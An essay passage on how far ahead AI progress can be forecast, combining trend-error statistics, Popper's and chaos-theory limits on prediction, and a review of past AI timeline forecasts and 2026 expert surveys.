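Listing the possible histories is practical only when there are few of them. Ten independent choices between two options produce 1,024. A forecaster with an 80% chance of predicting each choice correctly would have an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

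### Errors around a trend

Many AI forecasts extend a trend, and economists have tested how well this works for other technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a simple model of costs:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, μ is its average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks don't fade, so if a bad year leaves costs higher than expected, the next year's improvement starts from that higher level.

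To forecast h years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes and assume that the average will continue. This can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks accumulate. If they are independent, h of them have a total variance of σ²h.
- Past shocks distort the estimate of μ. An average of m changes has variance σ²/m, and using it for h years multiplies the error by h, so the variance is σ²h²/m.

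The variance of the whole error is therefore about

σ²(h + h²/m)

Suppose effective compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, which is about fourfold, and yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 orders. Growth in a typical year is then between 2.5-fold and 6.3-fold. With ten years of data and a ten-year horizon, the variance of the forecast error is 0.04 × (10 + 10) = 0.8, so the typical error is √0.8, or about 0.9 orders of magnitude. That is about 1.5 years of growth. Estimating the shocks' standard deviation from the same ten years makes the error slightly larger.

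Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by pretending to stand at past dates and forecasting what came next. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies that included transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. The squared errors grew with the horizon about as expected, but were roughly twice as large as the simple formula implies. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. The last column of this table makes the same adjustment to the example:

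| Years ahead | Typical error, orders of magnitude | The same in years of growth | In years, if shocks carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

These errors grow far more slowly than those of a chaotic system. In a chaotic system where errors grew fivefold each year, an error of 0.2 orders of magnitude would exceed 60,000 orders of magnitude within eight years if nothing limited it.

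A σ of 0.2 may be too low, though. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies which improve faster also improve less steadily, and they fitted two curves to this relationship. For growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, one curve gives a σ of about 0.28 and the other about 0.46. Both values are extrapolations, because no technology in their data improved that fast. With these values, a ten-year forecast would typically be wrong by roughly three to five years if shocks carry over. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, and a forecaster can't know in advance which technologies will turn out like that.

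*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that knowing an industry's future production only slightly improves forecasts of its costs. The paper compares simple time trends with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall with the total amount produced so far. The two kinds of forecast usually miss in the same direction by a similar amount.

Even an error of five years is small next to the experts' 26-year range, so most of that range must come from something other than noise in the trend. A likely source is uncertainty about the link between compute and ability. Even if we knew how much compute a developer will have in 2036, we wouldn't know what the resulting model will be able to do.

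### Limits that more data could not remove

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody could predict the course of history, even in principle. According to McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that we can't predict this growth by scientific methods because we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. He concluded that there can be no theory of history that works like theoretical physics. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food.

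Popper also explained why success in astronomy is a poor guide to forecasting society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that we can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and society is none of these. He distinguished laws, which are universal, from trends, which can reverse when the conditions behind them change. The growth of AI compute is a trend in this sense, since most of it came from rising budgets. A forecast that compute will grow a hundredfold by 2030 if spending keeps growing at this rate is the sort of conditional prediction Popper accepted, but without the condition it would be what he called a prophecy.

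Popper's argument is convincing about the content of discoveries. Anyone who could have fully described the transformer in 2005 would have invented it. But people can predict that a field will keep improving without knowing how. Farmer and Lafond could forecast the price of solar panels without knowing any future inventions in solar power. The argument therefore limits forecasts of what will be invented more than forecasts of when capabilities will arrive, unless a capability depends on one particular idea. McDonough notes that Popper conceded he had not ruled out every kind of social prediction.

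A forecast can also change what it describes. McDonough observes that Marx's account of how capitalism would fall showed capitalists what they needed to fix. Similarly, a prediction of rapid AI progress may help bring it about by attracting investment, and a prediction of disaster may help prevent it by leading companies to slow down.

Arthur proposed a different limit. He imagined economists who knew about every future war, earthquake and new technology, and who had perfect equations for supply and demand. Their model would still be finite, so it would leave out some small events, and increasing returns could magnify those events into different outcomes. He compared this to weather forecasting, where the network of instruments would have to be finer than the smallest eddy. If he is right, the limit applies only where returns are increasing. Even there, the economists could list the possible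 outcomes and estimate their odds, though they couldn't predict which one would happen.

Two papers from 1991 applied chaos theory to history. Boyle summarises both in *Volume 30*, a collection of abstracts from the journal *History and Theory*. George Reisch argued that historians can't explain events over long periods by deriving them from general laws, because they would need to know the starting conditions exactly. The problem shrinks as the period gets shorter, so he concluded that a good explanation has to proceed scene by scene, like a story. Donald McCloskey argued that large results can have small causes, which makes it hard for historians to know which details to include.

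In an abstract published by History and Theory, other philosophers replied that the comparison between history and chaotic systems "falls apart upon closer analysis" and is at best a very loose guide. Reisch answered that their objection would also bar historians from borrowing ideas from non-chaotic science. Reisch and McCloskey showed what would follow if history were chaotic, but they didn't show that it is, because neither side had equations for history.

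Heninger's case is much firmer because the physics of pinball is known. A companion article, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), uses chaos to argue that even an unlimited intellect would face limits if it had to obey the laws of physics. AI Impacts, which published this work, draws the fairly narrow conclusion that chaos makes certain predictions impossible for anyone, but other predictions about the same system often remain possible.

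Critics accept the mathematics but question how much it matters. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that these limits on prediction would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on Heninger's article *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that the more someone can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. For example, a driver can stay in a lane without predicting gusts of wind.

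Control can make a system easier to forecast, even for people who don't control it. We can predict where a car will be in a minute because the driver corrects for gusts of wind. AI companies also plan their compute years ahead and move money towards whatever works, which probably reduces the effect of chance on the trend in AI development. The forecast then depends on the companies keeping the same goals.

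None of these writers measured how fast small differences grow in AI development. Measuring this directly would take at least two histories that began almost alike. Rival companies are a poor substitute because, unlike separate histories, they can copy one another. Still, comparing them suggests that AI development isn't chaotic. When OpenAI set a record on Epoch AI's index, another company usually matched it within a few months. If small leads in capability grew like errors in a weather forecast, the companies would have drifted far apart.

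### The record of AI forecasts

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010 and $1,000 personal computers by 2030. The hardware came early, with the fastest supercomputers passing his figure in the early 2000s and gaming cards costing less than $1,000 passing it in the late 2010s.

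Human-like ability did not arrive with the hardware, because nobody in 2010 knew how to make a supercomputer behave like a person. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but modern AI also needs an enormous amount to train one. He forecast a hardware trend fairly well over 30 years, but his link between hardware and ability was wrong or at least incomplete.

DeepMind's Shane Legg wrote on his blog in 2011 that his forecast for human-level AI had a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. He gave about the same date in 2023. It is too early to tell whether he was right, but his forecast looks much better now than most people in 2011 would have expected.

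In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median estimate was 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040.

The uncertainty in Cotra's forecast comes from the training compute that transformative AI would require, which she estimated by comparison with several biological quantities. The lowest, the computing a human brain does while growing up, was about 10^24 calculations. The highest, all the computing done by animal brains during evolution, was about 10^41. If effective compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, it takes about 28 years to get from the lowest figure to the highest. Language models had passed the lowest figure by 2022 without transforming the world, so that end of the range was too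 low.

She also expected better methods to halve the compute needed every two to three years, a gain of 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of about 3-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold gain in effective compute takes about eight years at her rate and five and a half at theirs. Her error was about a trend that researchers could have measured, and it had little to do with chance.

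Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published a story called *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, assuming that the earlier years had gone as he described. This is close to the scene-by-scene method Reisch recommended to historians. He anticipated training runs costing $100 million, models that reason in words before answering, and broad American controls on chip exports.

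His predictions about society were less accurate. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into four ideological territories by the mid-2020s. He also expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but a Meta program was already outscoring most human players in 2022.

Kokotajlo's success is evidence that a careful person could foresee much of the technology five years ahead, but it is weaker than it seems because people remember the scenarios that came true. If a hundred people had written such stories, the best one would have looked impressive even if all of them were partly guessing. All four forecasters also relied on growing compute, so their successes are not independent evidence.

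### What disagreement shows

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, in April and May 2026 and published the results in June. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked whether most of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, when. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

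Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert and the median superforecaster each put the chance of that at 80%. For the typical expert, the chance of AGI is therefore about 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Forecasters outside the panel expect much earlier dates, though some of those dates are for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts when an AI will be so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Such an AI could still be worse than the best lawyers or accountants at their work.

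The disagreement is only partly about definitions. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI could automate AI research (*Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration*, 2025). Some people expect this to transform the economy, and others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. They disagree about whether research would speed up enormously or soon be limited by the supply of chips and the need to run experiments.

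Such disagreement among forecasters is evidence of ignorance. If they understood a chaotic system well, they would agree about how uncertain it was. Ten meteorologists asked whether it will rain in London on a day three months from now should all give about the usual chance for the season. When one forecaster expects AGI around 2030 and another around 2060, they have different models, at least one of which is poor. AI might also be chaotic, but we can't infer that from their disagreement. Agreement wouldn't show that AI was predictable either, since everyone could share the same mistake.

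Short-term forecasts already show some of the ignorance. METR measures how long software tasks take human experts, and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

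The same experts gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so the experts' forecast implies one every 18 to 23 months. METR's update amounted to a whole doubling at once. This is only one measure, and it covers software, but it is a reason to suspect that the panel's distant dates are also too late.

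Forecasters have also changed their minds repeatedly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that their predicted dates for AGI moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. They seem to have reacted to each year's models. A forecaster who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it, so some movement in both directions is healthy. But if a year of releases can shift a forecast by years, the original forecast rested on little evidence.

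### How far ahead different questions can reach

Nobody has tested forecasts of the form or control of a technology as thoroughly as Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts of cost. The ranges below are therefore judgements:

| | Question | How far ahead a forecast is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | How much compute the largest models will use | Two years with some confidence, and ten years with an error of several years |
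| Timing | What AI will broadly be able to do | Perhaps three to five years |
| Form | Whether leading systems will be neural networks on highly parallel chips | Perhaps five years |
| Form | Which new method will bring the next large gain | Less than a year |
| Control | Which companies and countries could lead | Two or three years |
| Control | Which company will lead | A few months |

Compute is the easiest thing to forecast because much of what companies will use in 2028 is already under construction or on order. The ten-year trend is harder to forecast because it depends on budgets, which can't grow at their recent rate forever.

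What AI will be able to do is harder to forecast. In 2021, Kokotajlo foresaw a good deal of what AI would do by 2026, but nobody knows how much compute a distant milestone requires. A date for AGI in the 2040s is therefore little more than a guess about that requirement. A deliberate slowdown would add to the uncertainty, although the pauses companies have tried so far have modelled effects of only days or weeks.

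The general form of AI is fairly stable as long as chips, software and skills all favour neural networks. Particular methods are harder to predict, as Popper's argument would lead us to expect. Few people outside OpenAI could have described its first reasoning model a year before its release.

Control of AI is the hardest thing to forecast, because leads are short and a quarrel among founders or a government decision can change who holds the technology. The possible leaders are easier to predict, since only a few organisations have enough chips. If one of them gets far enough ahead to lock in its position, forecasting will become easier, but by then it will be too late for people who wanted a different outcome to change it.

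Faster progress would make it still harder to predict who will control AGI, even if AGI arrived on the same date. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a company with a one-month lead has 12% more of it than its rival. If AI automates research and growth rises to a hundredfold a year, the same lead gives the company 47% more. At fourfold a month, it has four times as much. Forecasters could then predict the year AGI arrives correctly and still have no idea who will control it, because that could depend on which company started a training run a few weeks earlier.
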